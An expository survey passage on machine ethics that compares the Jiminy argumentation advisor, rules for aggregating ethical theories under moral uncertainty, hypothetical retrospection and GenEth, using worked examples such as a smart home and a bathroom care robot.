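The 2023 version no longer relies on an order of values. It first works out separately what each stakeholder's norms recommend. A dilemma exists if the accepted sets contain conflicting obligations. Jiminy can then go through three stages, stopping at the first one that removes the conflict. The article applies them to a different example, but the smart home's norms can illustrate each stage.

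The first stage puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph, so that one stakeholder's argument can attack another's. If the teenager has a prescription for the marijuana, the home should still alert the police under the legal system's norms alone. In the joint graph, the teenager's argument defeats the legal one, without any need to rank the teenager above the law. If the marijuana is recreational, this stage produces the same two accepted sets as in 2019, and the dilemma remains.

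The second stage combines the norms themselves, so one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's n6 forbids reporting customers "unless the law requires it", and the legal norms n7 and n8 do require it. This defeats the manufacturer's argument against alerting the police, and its n5, to obey the law, now supports alerting them. The dilemma remains because the parents still oppose it. A majority vote would have gone two to one against alerting the police before this stage and two to one in favour after it.

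In the third stage, Jiminy applies its own rules, rather than any stakeholder's, to give one stakeholder priority over another in a particular context. One rule might give the parents priority over the law when a child's behaviour endangers nobody else, and the home would then alert only the parents. Another might give the law priority whenever drugs are involved, and the home would alert the police. The outcome at this stage therefore depends on which of these rules people have written into Jiminy.

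These norms would need some changes to work in the 2023 formal system, which does not let one obligation trigger another. The parents' argument moves from "the parents should be alerted" to n3, which applies only if they have been alerted. Under the 2023 rules, the parents could not use n3 until the home had actually alerted them.

### A smart speaker that detects a threat

The example in *The Jiminy Advisor* itself is a smart speaker that records its users and detects a critical danger to society. The stakeholders supply six norms:

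- Law: the manufacturer's device should comply with the law.
- Law: a company doing business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- User: a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy.
- User: a device that finds a threat should report it to the authorities.
- Manufacturer: a device that finds a threat should collect data without the users' explicit permission.
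- Manufacturer: being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The designers also list which obligations conflict. For example, the user's norms require both protecting privacy and reporting the threat. The first obligation attacks the second, and it prevails when Jiminy considers the user alone.

| Step | What Jiminy could recommend |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder separately | Law: comply with the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission |
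| Stage 1, joint graph | Either collect data without permission and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| Stage 2, combined norms | Either comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR; or collect data without permission and report the threat; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| Stage 3, priorities | Comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR |

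Combining the norms made the dilemma worse. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the legal norm about the GDPR together produce an argument for complying with the GDPR that neither stakeholder could build alone. This argument attacks the argument for collecting data without permission, which had defeated the general duty to comply with the law. That duty is defensible again, which increases the number of accepted sets from two to three.

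The third stage uses rules that give the law priority over the manufacturer when a device collects data. The law also has priority over the user when the device finds a threat; otherwise the user has priority over the law. The duty to report a threat still comes from the user's own norms, and it survives because the law's argument defeats the user's other norm, which protects privacy.

In a variation, the designers replace the legal norm about the GDPR with a permission not to protect privacy. Permissions override obligations in Jiminy because they represent exceptions. The second stage now leaves a single accepted set, under which the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat. The speaker therefore needs no priorities between stakeholders.

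The list of conflicts influences these results as much as the norms do. In the example, the list includes a conflict between protecting privacy and complying with the law, but none between protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR, which is itself a law. A lawyer might well dispute that. But all stakeholders share one list, so none of them can challenge it with an argument inside the system.

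The result also depends on how an accepted set is defined. Dung's "grounded" extension is a more cautious alternative that contains only unattacked arguments and those they defend, directly or through a chain of other arguments. The designers note that it is efficient to compute and always unique, but often yields no recommendation. In the speaker's first stage, every obligation has an attacker and none has an unattacked defender, so the grounded extension contains no obligations. Jiminy's definition would count the dilemma as resolved, because no two accepted obligations conflict, but the speaker would have no advice to follow.

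### Three other systems that use arguments

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, also use an argument graph, but they use it to apply one agreed set of moral principles. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) designed an adjudicating agent that has to act on conflicting reports from other agents. Weighted assumption-based argumentation (2025) gives some arguments more weight than others.

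| System | Input | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Jiminy | Norms from each stakeholder, shared facts, a list of conflicts, priority rules | Finds accepted sets, and adds priorities if a dilemma remains |
| Baum and colleagues | Ranked moral principles, and probabilities for unknown facts | Sums the normative forces of the arguments for and against each option |
| Bringsjord and colleagues | Reports from other agents, with levels of likelihood, and ethical principles | Compares the strength of the competing arguments |
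| Weighted assumption-based argumentation | Rules, assumptions and weights | Uses the weights of arguments to work out how strong each attack is |

Baum and colleagues motivate their framework with a hospital robot that can either answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. Patients do not tell the robot how urgent their requests are, because they might exaggerate to get faster service. The robot has to estimate whether a patient wants a glass of water or needs resuscitation.

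Suppose a robot finds a patient who needs resuscitation now, but its battery is too low to resuscitate the patient and still reach the charging station. If it recharges instead, it has a 60% chance of saving two other people later. With these invented numbers, recharging saves 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 lives on average, compared with 1 for helping the patient, so a robot that maximised expected lives saved would leave. Baum and colleagues argue that the robot should stay, partly because nobody would trust a robot they had seen turn away from a dying patient.

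The designers therefore restrict the robot with explicit principles, which they sort into ranked groups, with equal rank within each group. But adding up the principles' forces can override this ranking. If a principle about saving lives had a force of 10 and four lower-ranked principles about comfort had a force of 3 each, the comfort principles would prevail by 12 to 10. To preserve the ranking, the designers would have to set the forces so that no combination of lower principles could outweigh a higher one. Jiminy avoids this problem because it does not add arguments up. A second argument for the same conclusion helps only if it survives an attack that defeats the first, or defeats an attacker that the first could not.

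The adjudicating agent handles disagreements about facts. One agent may report that something is true, another that it is false, and a third that the evidence supports neither. The ethical principles are already fixed, but the adjudicating agent has to decide what to believe before it can apply them. Jiminy instead assumes that the stakeholders share all the basic facts and disagree about norms or about what the facts count as. A home with unreliable smoke sensors and stakeholders who disagree about norms would need both approaches.

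In assumption-based argumentation, one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions, much as the observation of recreational use attacks the child's assumption in the smart home. Weights would let a designer express how reliable that observation was, or how much a privacy norm mattered. But they would also require putting different ethical considerations on one scale, a problem that Jiminy's norms avoid.

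Worked examples illustrate how all three methods work, although weighted assumption-based argumentation also has an implementation in answer set programming. A fourth method, hypothetical retrospection, uses arguments to compare the possible outcomes of actions.

### What Jiminy can guarantee

The proofs in *The Jiminy Advisor* mainly show that an accepted set is consistent, meaning it never contains two conflicting obligations or an obligation that conflicts with an accepted permission. They do not show that the three stages will resolve a given dilemma, and the paper leaves to future work when each stage is sure to succeed. If a dilemma survives all three stages, Jiminy can let the agent choose freely or recommend the obligations from a largest group of accepted sets that do not conflict, but the paper does not settle which it should do.

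Speed is another open question. A short companion abstract to *The Jiminy Advisor* describes the method as tractable, but according to the full article, each stage adds arguments or attacks, which makes the number of candidate sets grow exponentially. For a self-driving car, the designers suggest that Jiminy give a quick recommendation and improve it until a deadline. But an early recommendation may differ from a later one. For example, the first stage leaves open the possibility that the speaker collects data without permission, which the third stage rules out.

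Neither version of Jiminy has a reported implementation or user trial. The evidence consists of proofs and examples worked out on paper. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses a Jiminy advisor with an agent that learns from rewards.

The method's main attraction is that the system can give people reasons for its decisions. If the parents ask why the home called the police, it can cite the norms behind the legal argument and explain what defeated each objection. Liao and colleagues argue that ordinary people need such explanations, because a formal proof of the system's behaviour is useful mainly to regulators. But the explanation eventually reaches a norm or priority that the system cannot justify. For example, the home can tell the parents that the law has priority when drugs are involved, but not why it should.

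### Who writes the norms

Stakeholders have to write their norms in advance. The simplest method is to fill in a table with what the device should do in each listed situation. This is easy but can cover only a few situations. More general norms cover more, but somebody has to translate a family's wishes or a statute into them. In 2019, Liao and colleagues described the form a stakeholder's document should take as an open problem.

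Jiminy can miss an ethical problem that nobody foresaw, because it treats a situation as morally sensitive only if the situation satisfies all the conditions of at least one norm. Otherwise the agent follows its ordinary program, even if most people would see the problem at once. The designers reply that laws do not cover every danger either, and that stakeholders can amend their norms later.

The priority rules are harder to justify, because their purpose is to favour one stakeholder over another. *The Jiminy Advisor* assumes they are given and that their source depends on the application. It includes a safeguard that stops a stakeholder from gaining priority through a claim that another stakeholder's argument defeats. For example, a rule might favour the law in dangerous situations. The legal system's norms could not trigger that rule merely by classifying marijuana as dangerous if another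 stakeholder successfully argued against the classification.

The treatment of permissions leaves a loophole. In the 2023 definitions, a permission overrides a conflicting obligation no matter who supplied it, and the priorities in the third stage apply only between arguments of the same type. The parents could therefore rewrite n3 as a permission not to alert the police, which would defeat the legal obligation in the first stage even if a rule put the law above the family. The designers rely on other stakeholders to scrutinise the norms, which are public, but publishing the norms also helps anyone who wants to exploit the loophole. Liao and colleagues warned in 2019 that a user who submitted norms after seeing everyone else's might have an unfair advantage.

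## Scoring and voting across ethical theories

Jiminy compares arguments without putting moral considerations on a numerical scale. If each ethical theory can score or rank the options, an agent can instead combine the theories by adding up their scores or by voting. Philosophers study such rules as ways to act under moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which ethical theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows what the nets would achieve, she may not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

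In their framework, a decision-maker has a credence in each theory, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly they believe it. Each theory gives every option a choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Some theories supply numerical scores, while others only rank the options.

### Four rules for the same decision

Suppose the robot outside the bathroom has three theories. Theory 1 treats the snooze as a promise, and theories 2 and 3 are versions of utilitarianism. The numbers are invented.

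| Theory | Credence | A: wait | B: use the thermal camera | C: call the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The robot could use any of these combination rules:

- Follow the most credible theory. This is theory 1, so the robot waits.
- Hold a credence-weighted vote. Each theory votes for its top option, and the vote counts for as much as the credence. Calling the daughter wins by 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 to 0.40.
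- Maximise expected choiceworthiness. The robot multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.
- Allow vetoes. Any theory can rule out an option that it scores at 0. Theory 1 rules out calling and the other two rule out waiting, so the robot uses the camera.

In symbols, the expected choiceworthiness of an option a is

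EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a)

where c(t) is the credence in theory t and t(a) is the score that t gives to a. The totals are:

- Wait: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 4
- Camera: 0.40 × 8 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.15
- Call: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 6

The robot therefore uses the camera under this rule too.

Following the most credible theory is simple, but it ignores theories with a combined credence of 0.60. The result also depends on how the designer counts theories. If the designer programmed theories 2 and 3 as one theory, utilitarianism, its credence would be 0.60 and the robot would call the daughter.

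Voting takes every theory into account but ignores how strongly each one favours its first choice. Counting second choices does not help here. A Borda count gives an option one point for each option it beats, weighted by credence, and the totals are 0.8 for waiting, 1.0 for the camera and 1.2 for calling. The camera's advantage is that all three theories score it fairly high, which rankings cannot show. (Cardoso and colleagues' utilitarian arbiter would miss this compromise too.)

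Giving each theory a veto stops the agent from doing what that theory most firmly objects to, but may leave it with no permissible option. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, illustrate this with a content moderation program that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical record. Leaving it up preserves the record and keeps public-domain material available, but fails to protect the child's dignity. If the program requires at least two considerations in favour of an option, only leaving the photograph up is permissible. If any consideration against an option can veto it, neither option is permissible, even though the program must choose one.

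MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default rule. They depart from it when the theories do not supply the numbers needed to define the expectation.

### Comparing one theory's scores with another's

The scores in the bathroom case all run from 0 to 10, which makes them look comparable. But theory 1 contains nothing to show that 10 of its points matter as much as 10 of theory 2's. Many theories provide at most an interval scale, which fixes how large the differences between options are relative to one another but leaves the unit and the zero point open. On such a scale, as MacAskill and colleagues explain, any set of scores

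k × t(a) + c, with k > 0

represents the same theory as t(a). Theory 1 holds that the gap between the camera and calling is four times the gap between waiting and the camera (8 points against 2). Multiplying its scores by ten gives 100, 80 and 0, which preserves that ratio and so expresses the same moral view.

However, the robot now waits, because waiting scores 0.40 × 100 = 40, using the camera 32 + 2.45 + 1.5 = 35.95, and calling 6. The robot uses the camera if the multiplier for theory 1 is between about 0.64 and 4.94, calls the daughter if it is lower, and waits if it is higher. A designer who is unsure about the multiplier could at least check whether all plausible values lead to the same choice.

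Changing the zero point causes a different problem. Adding 1 to every score does not change which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness, but it removes all the zeros, so the veto rule no longer excludes any option. That rule needs a real boundary between acceptable and unacceptable options, which an interval scale does not provide.

One remedy for the arbitrary unit is to divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are.

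| Theory | Standard deviation | Wait | Camera | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32 | 2.31 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.19 | 0 | 1.67 | 2.39 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0 | 1.46 | 2.43 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.93 | 1.69 | 1.44 |

The camera wins again. If theory 1's scores are ten times larger, their standard deviation is too, so the table stays the same. MacAskill and colleagues call a method of this kind "variance voting".

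The remedy gives every theory the same influence per unit of credence, even when a decision is trivial under one theory and grave under another. It also makes the choice depend on which options are listed. Suppose the robot could also send the thermal image to a neighbour, which scores −90 under theory 1 and 0 under the other two. Nobody would choose this option, but it raises the standard deviation of theory 1's scores from 4.3 to 41.7, so the rescaled differences between theory 1's other scores shrink nearly to zero. Calling the daughter now totals 1.39 and the camera 0.99, so the robot calls her, although every theory's original scores for these two options are unchanged.

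Without adjustment, a theory that assigns very large scores can dominate the result. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, call an outcome "fanatical" when a theory with little support has an outsized effect. For example, a theory with a credence of 0.01 that scored the camera at −1,000 would take 10 points off the camera's total, more than the 7.15 points it receives from the other theories. Absolute prohibitions are especially prone to this problem, because any finite score for them is a guess and an infinite one would outweigh everything else.

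### Arrow's theorem and the discursive dilemma

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a method of combining rankings cannot have every property that people might want from it. Applied to ethical theories, his conditions are these:

- If every theory ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how the theories rank those two.
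- No single theory always determines the combined ranking.

When there are at least three options, no method can satisfy all of these conditions and also produce a complete, consistent ranking from every possible set of rankings. Following the most credible theory breaks the last condition, and a Borda count breaks the middle one. Majority votes between pairs of options can form a cycle. If three theories have equal credence and rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the credence.

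The theorem still allows an agent to make a reasonable choice from rankings in some cases. In the bathroom case, calling the daughter beats every other option by 0.60 to 0.40, so there is no circle. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that designers have to decide which conditions matter most in a particular context.

Arrow's theorem also does not rule out maximising expected choiceworthiness, because this rule uses more information than rankings contain. If the theories' scores share a common scale, the rule can satisfy all three conditions. But if the designer has to rescale the scores to create one, the second condition fails, which is why the option of sending the image to a neighbour could change the choice between the camera and the call.

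The discursive dilemma concerns votes on reasons. Suppose the robot should look in only if both a fall is likely and a likely fall overrides the snooze. Three reasoners with equal votes judge the matter as follows.

| Reasoner | Is a fall likely? | Would a likely fall override the snooze? | Should the robot look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
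| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reasoner is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for looking and rejects the conclusion. The designer must choose whether the reasoners vote on the reasons or on the action. This dilemma does not arise for an agent that combines only scores or rankings of whole options, as in the bathroom case. The dilemma matters if the agent also explains its decision by citing reasons that most of its reasoners accept, because those reasons may support the opposite decision.

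### Applying constraints before scores

An agent can combine a veto with expected choiceworthiness by removing forbidden options first and scoring the rest. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose this for AI systems whose instructions contain values that sometimes conflict, such as truth and kindness in medical counselling. They call the rule constrained expected choiceworthiness:

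a* = the admissible action a with the highest Σ c(t) × E[W<sub>t</sub>(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, W<sub>t</sub> is the choiceworthiness function of theory t, and E is the expected value given uncertainty about the facts.

Before using this rule, the system checks whether better measurement would remove the conflict. If so, the designers should fix the measurement, because the apparent clash of values comes from a poor proxy for one of them. Otherwise, the system applies its hard constraints, calculates the expected choiceworthiness of the remaining actions, and logs the rule it used. It also tells the user when it has made a significant trade-off.

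Hughes and Nguyen provisionally accept rescaling each theory so that its worst admissible action scores 0 and its best scores 1. If a theory's scores range from −2 to 6, the system converts a score w to (w + 2)/8. If a constraint bars the robot from sending images to neighbours, that option is removed before rescaling and cannot distort the scale, and the camera wins again.

They also remark that changing the credences in two theories from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 can reverse a choice between a blunt and a gently framed answer. They give no scores, and their own rescaling would prevent the reversal. With two options and two theories that disagree, the rescaled scores are 1 for the option each theory favours and 0 for the other. The totals therefore equal the credences, and the first theory's option still wins by 0.7 to 0.3. A reversal requires a larger gap between the answers' scores under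 the second theory. If the gap is 1 point under the first theory and 4 points under the second, the totals go from 0.9 against 0.4 to 0.7 against 1.2. The reversal depends on this difference in stakes between the theories, which the rescaling removes.

Hughes and Nguyen propose that the system stop calculating if small changes in the credences or weights change which option it prefers. It should then disclose that the values do not determine a choice, and either offer a limited set of options or refer the decision to someone else. Their toy test suite has five kinds of case and checks whether a system follows this procedure. They leave comparing the system's decisions with independent human judgements to future work.

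### Credences that depend on the context

So far the credence in a theory has been the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil argue that credence should depend on the context, because a theory may be harder to apply well in some situations than in others. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. One room contains scarce insulin, another contains an unconscious patient, and the robot can deal with only one fire.

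The robot has a rule to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which favours saving the patient. Its utilitarian calculation favours saving the insulin, because the robot predicts that the blockade will continue and many diabetics will need the supply. But the robot has little time and computing power, and a more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon. The utilitarian score for saving the insulin is therefore unreliable, unlike the score for saving the patient.

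Szabo and Modgil represent this with a "credence profile", a separate set of credences for each action. A contextual feature assigns each pair of an action and a theory a number greater than 0 and at most 1. In the example, limited resources give utilitarianism a value of 0.1 for the insulin room, which reduces the credence in utilitarianism for that action only. Other features, such as the novelty of a situation, should lower the credence in rule-based theories. For instance, the people who banned vehicles from a park did not anticipate an ambulance coming for an injured person.

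Szabo and Modgil show that a broad class of combination rules, including maximising expected choiceworthiness, then violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another if every theory does. An invented variation on their example, in which both theories favour the insulin, shows how this can happen. Each theory starts with a credence of 0.5. For the insulin room, the robot multiplies the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 and then rescales the credences to add up to 1.

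| | Insulin room | Patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 10 | 9 |
| Rule-based score | 2 | 1 |
| Credence in utilitarianism | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Credence in the rule-based theory | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.7 | 5 |

The robot saves the patient, although the insulin scores higher under both theories. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, one hospital may have better survival rates than another for both mild and serious cases, but a worse overall rate because more of its cases are serious. Szabo and Modgil argue that the violation is not necessarily a fault, and that it shows the limits of combining theories without considering context.

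That defence is less convincing if the zero points of the scales are arbitrary. Subtracting 9 from both utilitarian scores in the table would leave the utilitarian view unchanged. The insulin room would then score 1.9 and the patient's room 0.5, so the robot would save the insulin. A shift like this never affects the choice with ordinary credences, but it can with a credence profile. Designers who use a profile therefore need to be able to compare the theories' zero points as well as their units.

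The robot could instead treat the unreliable prediction as uncertainty about facts. Baum and Slavkovik define a version of expected choiceworthiness that assigns probabilities to combinations of contexts and theories. With it, the robot could consider both a world in which the blockade ends and one in which it continues, without lowering its confidence in utilitarianism. But it would need a reasonable probability for each, which a small robot in a burning building may be unable to work out.

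### Choosing what the agent would regret least

Hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, does not need a common scale. The decision-maker imagines each possible outcome of each action and asks whether the choice would still seem justified in hindsight. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) turned this into an algorithm to combine theories that score options with theories that only permit or forbid them. The difference between these two kinds of theory also caused trouble for a voting method in agents that learn from rewards.

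Their introductory example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who takes the apple can reproach themselves for giving up a good chance of something far better. Someone who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing, but can defend the gamble as reasonable. The procedure therefore favours the toss. Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people also feel regret about things they could not have known. He asks whether the decision was flawed given the information available at the time.

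The algorithm works as follows.

1. It receives a list of actions, the possible outcomes of each and their probabilities.
2. For every outcome, it creates an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable.
3. It compares each argument with the arguments for other actions, using two questions for each ethical theory. Did this outcome violate a principle that the other outcome did not? And did this action have a higher probability of violating it than the other action? If both answers are yes, the other argument attacks this one. For utilitarianism, the questions are whether the other outcome had a higher utility and whether the other action had a higher expected utility.
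4. It adds up the probabilities of each action's outcomes whose arguments escape attack. This total is the action's acceptability, and the algorithm picks the action with the highest.

Because of the second question, the argument for a gamble survives a bad outcome if the gamble had the better prospects.

Kolker and colleagues tested the algorithm on a single invented scenario. A student asks a university's automated library for help the night before an exam. The library could recommend a useful book it identified from other students' borrowing records, or ignore those records. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it, and using it raises the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out their data was used. The overall chance of passing after a recommendation is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%.

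| What the library takes into account | Choice |
|---|---|
| Passing is worth +1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth +1, others finding out −1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth +1, others finding out −5 | Ignore |
| Others finding out is immeasurably more important than passing | Ignore |
| Passing is worth +1, and a rule forbids using the data | Ignore |

In the first run, the only argument under attack is the one for ignoring the records when the student fails. This outcome has a probability of 0.7, so ignoring the records has an acceptability of 0.3, while recommending the book has 1. In the third run, ignoring the records has an expected utility of 0.30, only slightly above the 0.54 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.29 for recommending the book. The choice would reverse if discovery lowered the utility by less than 4.8 points.

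In the last run, the rule against using the data attacks every argument for recommending the book, which reduces the recommendation's acceptability to 0. Kolker and colleagues report an acceptability of 0.3 for ignoring the records, because the utilitarian attack on failing the exam still applies. Their printed pseudocode would give 1, since it cancels an attack when the two theories disagree. The library ignores the records either way, but the difference could change the decision in a closer case.

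The fourth run uses "utility classes", which let designers treat one kind of good or harm as more important than any amount of another. Designers then don't have to decide how many apples are worth a holiday. But a higher class takes priority however unlikely the benefit is, so the agent would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that simple combinations of incompatible theories can produce "worst of both worlds" solutions.

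### Planning several steps ahead

The library makes one decision, but a robot often has to choose a sequence of actions whose later steps depend on what happens. Kolker and colleagues extended hypothetical retrospection to such plans in 2025. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities, and add several ethical theories. Stakeholders can rank the theories or give some of them equal rank. If a plan is better under a higher-ranked theory, objections based on lower-ranked theories do not count against it.

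The planning algorithm has two stages. It first searches for plans that no other plan beats outright, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every moral consideration and better on at least one. A heuristic estimates how promising each state is, so the search can skip some of them. The algorithm then lists the possible histories of each surviving plan and compares them with the two questions. It picks the plan with the lowest "non-acceptability":

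N(plan) = Σ P(h) × (number of attacks on h)

The sum covers every history h that could result from the plan, and P(h) is its probability.

The method can also include ordinary goals and costs. Without them, a system that managed a company's investments might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt. Designers therefore set a budget, and the algorithm discards any plan whose expected cost exceeds it. It then picks the remaining plan with the lowest non-acceptability, breaking ties by lowest expected cost.

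Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a dilemma from the philosophical literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it, and she might die if he does. In the simulation, Hal's next delivery is 200 minutes away and he can act every 10 minutes. He can wait, go to Carla's house, search for the insulin, steal it, and leave her a small or large payment. One theory counts only Hal's welfare, another counts only Carla's, and others concern theft.

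| Theories and their ranking | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait at home | 0 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on theft, equal rank | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on uncompensated theft, both above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the large payment | 0.147 |

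A plan can have a non-acceptability of 0 even when the theories disagree about it. For example, when Hal's welfare ranks first, any chance of saving him justifies any risk to Carla, because the theory concerned with her welfare can no longer attack the plan. Adding an equally ranked ban on theft makes stealing harder to defend but does not change the choice. Non-acceptability falls from 0.237 to 0.147 when compensation is allowed, but Carla's welfare also ranks lower in that run, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to the payment.

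The problem was small, with 286 combinations of state and time, and each configuration took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with plan length, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

If the outcomes of all the options are certain and all the theories have equal rank, the counting rule is a Borda count without the credences. Each theory adds one attack on an option for every alternative it prefers to that option. In the bathroom case, waiting would receive four attacks, the camera three and calling the daughter two, so the robot would call her. The rule avoids comparing scores between theories, but it also misses the compromise visible in the scores.

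### What the credences stand for

A credence of 0.40 in theory 1 could mean that the robot is 40% confident that the theory is true, or that 40% of the people concerned accept it. MacAskill and colleagues use credences in the first sense. Szabo and Modgil mainly treat them as a proxy for the share of people who support each theory. The arithmetic is the same, but a good philosophical argument should change the robot's confidence, while a change in the population should change the shares.

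Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways for an AI system to handle moral disagreement:

- Moral solutions apply an ethical theory or set of principles and largely ignore the details of the disagreement.
- Compromise solutions use people's views to find a fair or acceptable decision, for example by voting.
- Epistemic solutions treat people's views as evidence about what is morally right. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is an epistemic solution if the credences come from such evidence.

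Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest. Designers who simply choose a theory may choose the wrong one. They could instead look for principles that everyone accepts, but such agreement will often be incomplete. They could also ask what people would agree to without knowing their own position in society, but people can dispute both the answer and its relevance.

The choice between compromise and epistemic solutions is harder. Advocates of compromise argue that people are more likely to accept a decision that reflects their views. Robinson replies that an epistemic solution can also give everyone an equal say, and that no compromise is guaranteed to be accepted. Another argument for compromise is that many people together may judge better than one. But if ethics is like physics, a popular vote might produce a "folk morality" as unreliable as folk physics. Epistemic solutions aim directly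 at the truth, but they depend on knowing what counts as good evidence in ethics, which people also dispute.

People can disagree about the method as well as the decision. Some may want a vote on a seat-belt law, while others want the system to weigh the moral arguments. The system could hold a vote on which method to use, but it has to start with some rule that not everyone accepts. Robinson proposes choosing the approach with the least moral risk, which depends on the chance of a moral mistake and how bad it would be. The least risky approach may vary from case to case. A vote based on irrelevant data, such as people's shopping habits, could be riskier than a careful survey of moral philosophers, but with better data the vote could be less risky. Robinson acknowledges that this leaves open how to identify and weigh such risks. Weighing them also seems to require comparing how bad a mistake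 would be under different theories, which is the problem that made expected choiceworthiness difficult.

Baum and Slavkovik raise a related objection to systems that learn from or aggregate people's preferences. Designers who use these methods still take a moral position, because somebody has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which aggregation rule to use. In the bathroom case, even if the credences and scores all came from a survey of residents, the designer would still determine the robot's choice by picking a vote or a sum. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation moves the moral choices to another part of the system, where they may be harder to see. They disagree on this point with Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, should guide the alignment of AI with human values.

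A defender of social aggregation could reply that moving the choices is worthwhile, because people who disagree about a decision may still agree on a fair procedure. Baum and Slavkovik would allow aggregation, but they want designers to state the assumptions behind it so that people can challenge and revise them. They also argue that some decisions should not go to a collective vote. For example, someone who objects to nudity might want their own phone to block such images, whatever most users think. Similarly, the woman in the bathroom might have the right to decide whether her robot may look in. The designer would then have to decide how far that right extends if she has fallen and cannot answer.

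## Several ethical reasoners in agents that learn

In the systems described so far, people wrote the utilities, norms, priorities or credences, and the agent applied them. Some designers let the agent learn part of this instead, usually by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. It gradually finds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time.

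The designs differ in what the agent learns. The oldest, GenEth, learns the combination rule from cases that ethicists have judged. In three others, the ethical reasoners are fixed and the agent learns to satisfy them. In a fifth, the agent learns the moral reasons themselves. Designers usually put the ethics in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 22 papers that modify the reward function and 8 that modify the policy.

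### A combination rule learned from ethicists

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built GenEth in the 2010s, before most of the work on ethics in reinforcement learning. It learns from ethicists' judgments rather than from rewards. The ethicists give it pairs of actions and say which action in each pair is right, and it searches for a principle that reproduces their answers.

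GenEth describes an action by whole numbers that show how far it satisfies or violates each duty. To compare two actions, it subtracts the second action's numbers from the first's. The bathroom robot could compare looking in with waiting like this (the numbers are invented, and a real principle would cover more duties):

| Duty | Look in | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | 1 | −2 | 3 |
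| Respect privacy | −1 | 2 | −3 |

A learned principle is a list of conditions, each of which sets minimum differences. Writing Δh for the difference in preventing harm and Δp for the difference in respecting privacy, it might be:

(Δh ≥ 3 and Δp ≥ −3) or (Δh ≥ 0 and Δp ≥ 1)

The first action is preferable if the differences meet at least one condition. Looking in meets the first condition, so the robot looks in. After a fainter thud, waiting might violate the duty to prevent harm by only 1, which would lower Δh to 2, and looking in would meet neither condition. Waiting would not be preferable either, because with waiting as the first action the differences are −2 and 3, and both conditions require Δh to be at least 0. The robot would need a default or another case judged by the ethicists.

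Each condition marks off a region in a space with one dimension per duty. The Andersons' principle for a care robot had 13 regions. GenEth finds these regions by starting with a condition that every pair of actions meets, then raising its minimums until it excludes every pair in which the ethicists preferred the other action. It then adds conditions until they cover all the judged pairs.

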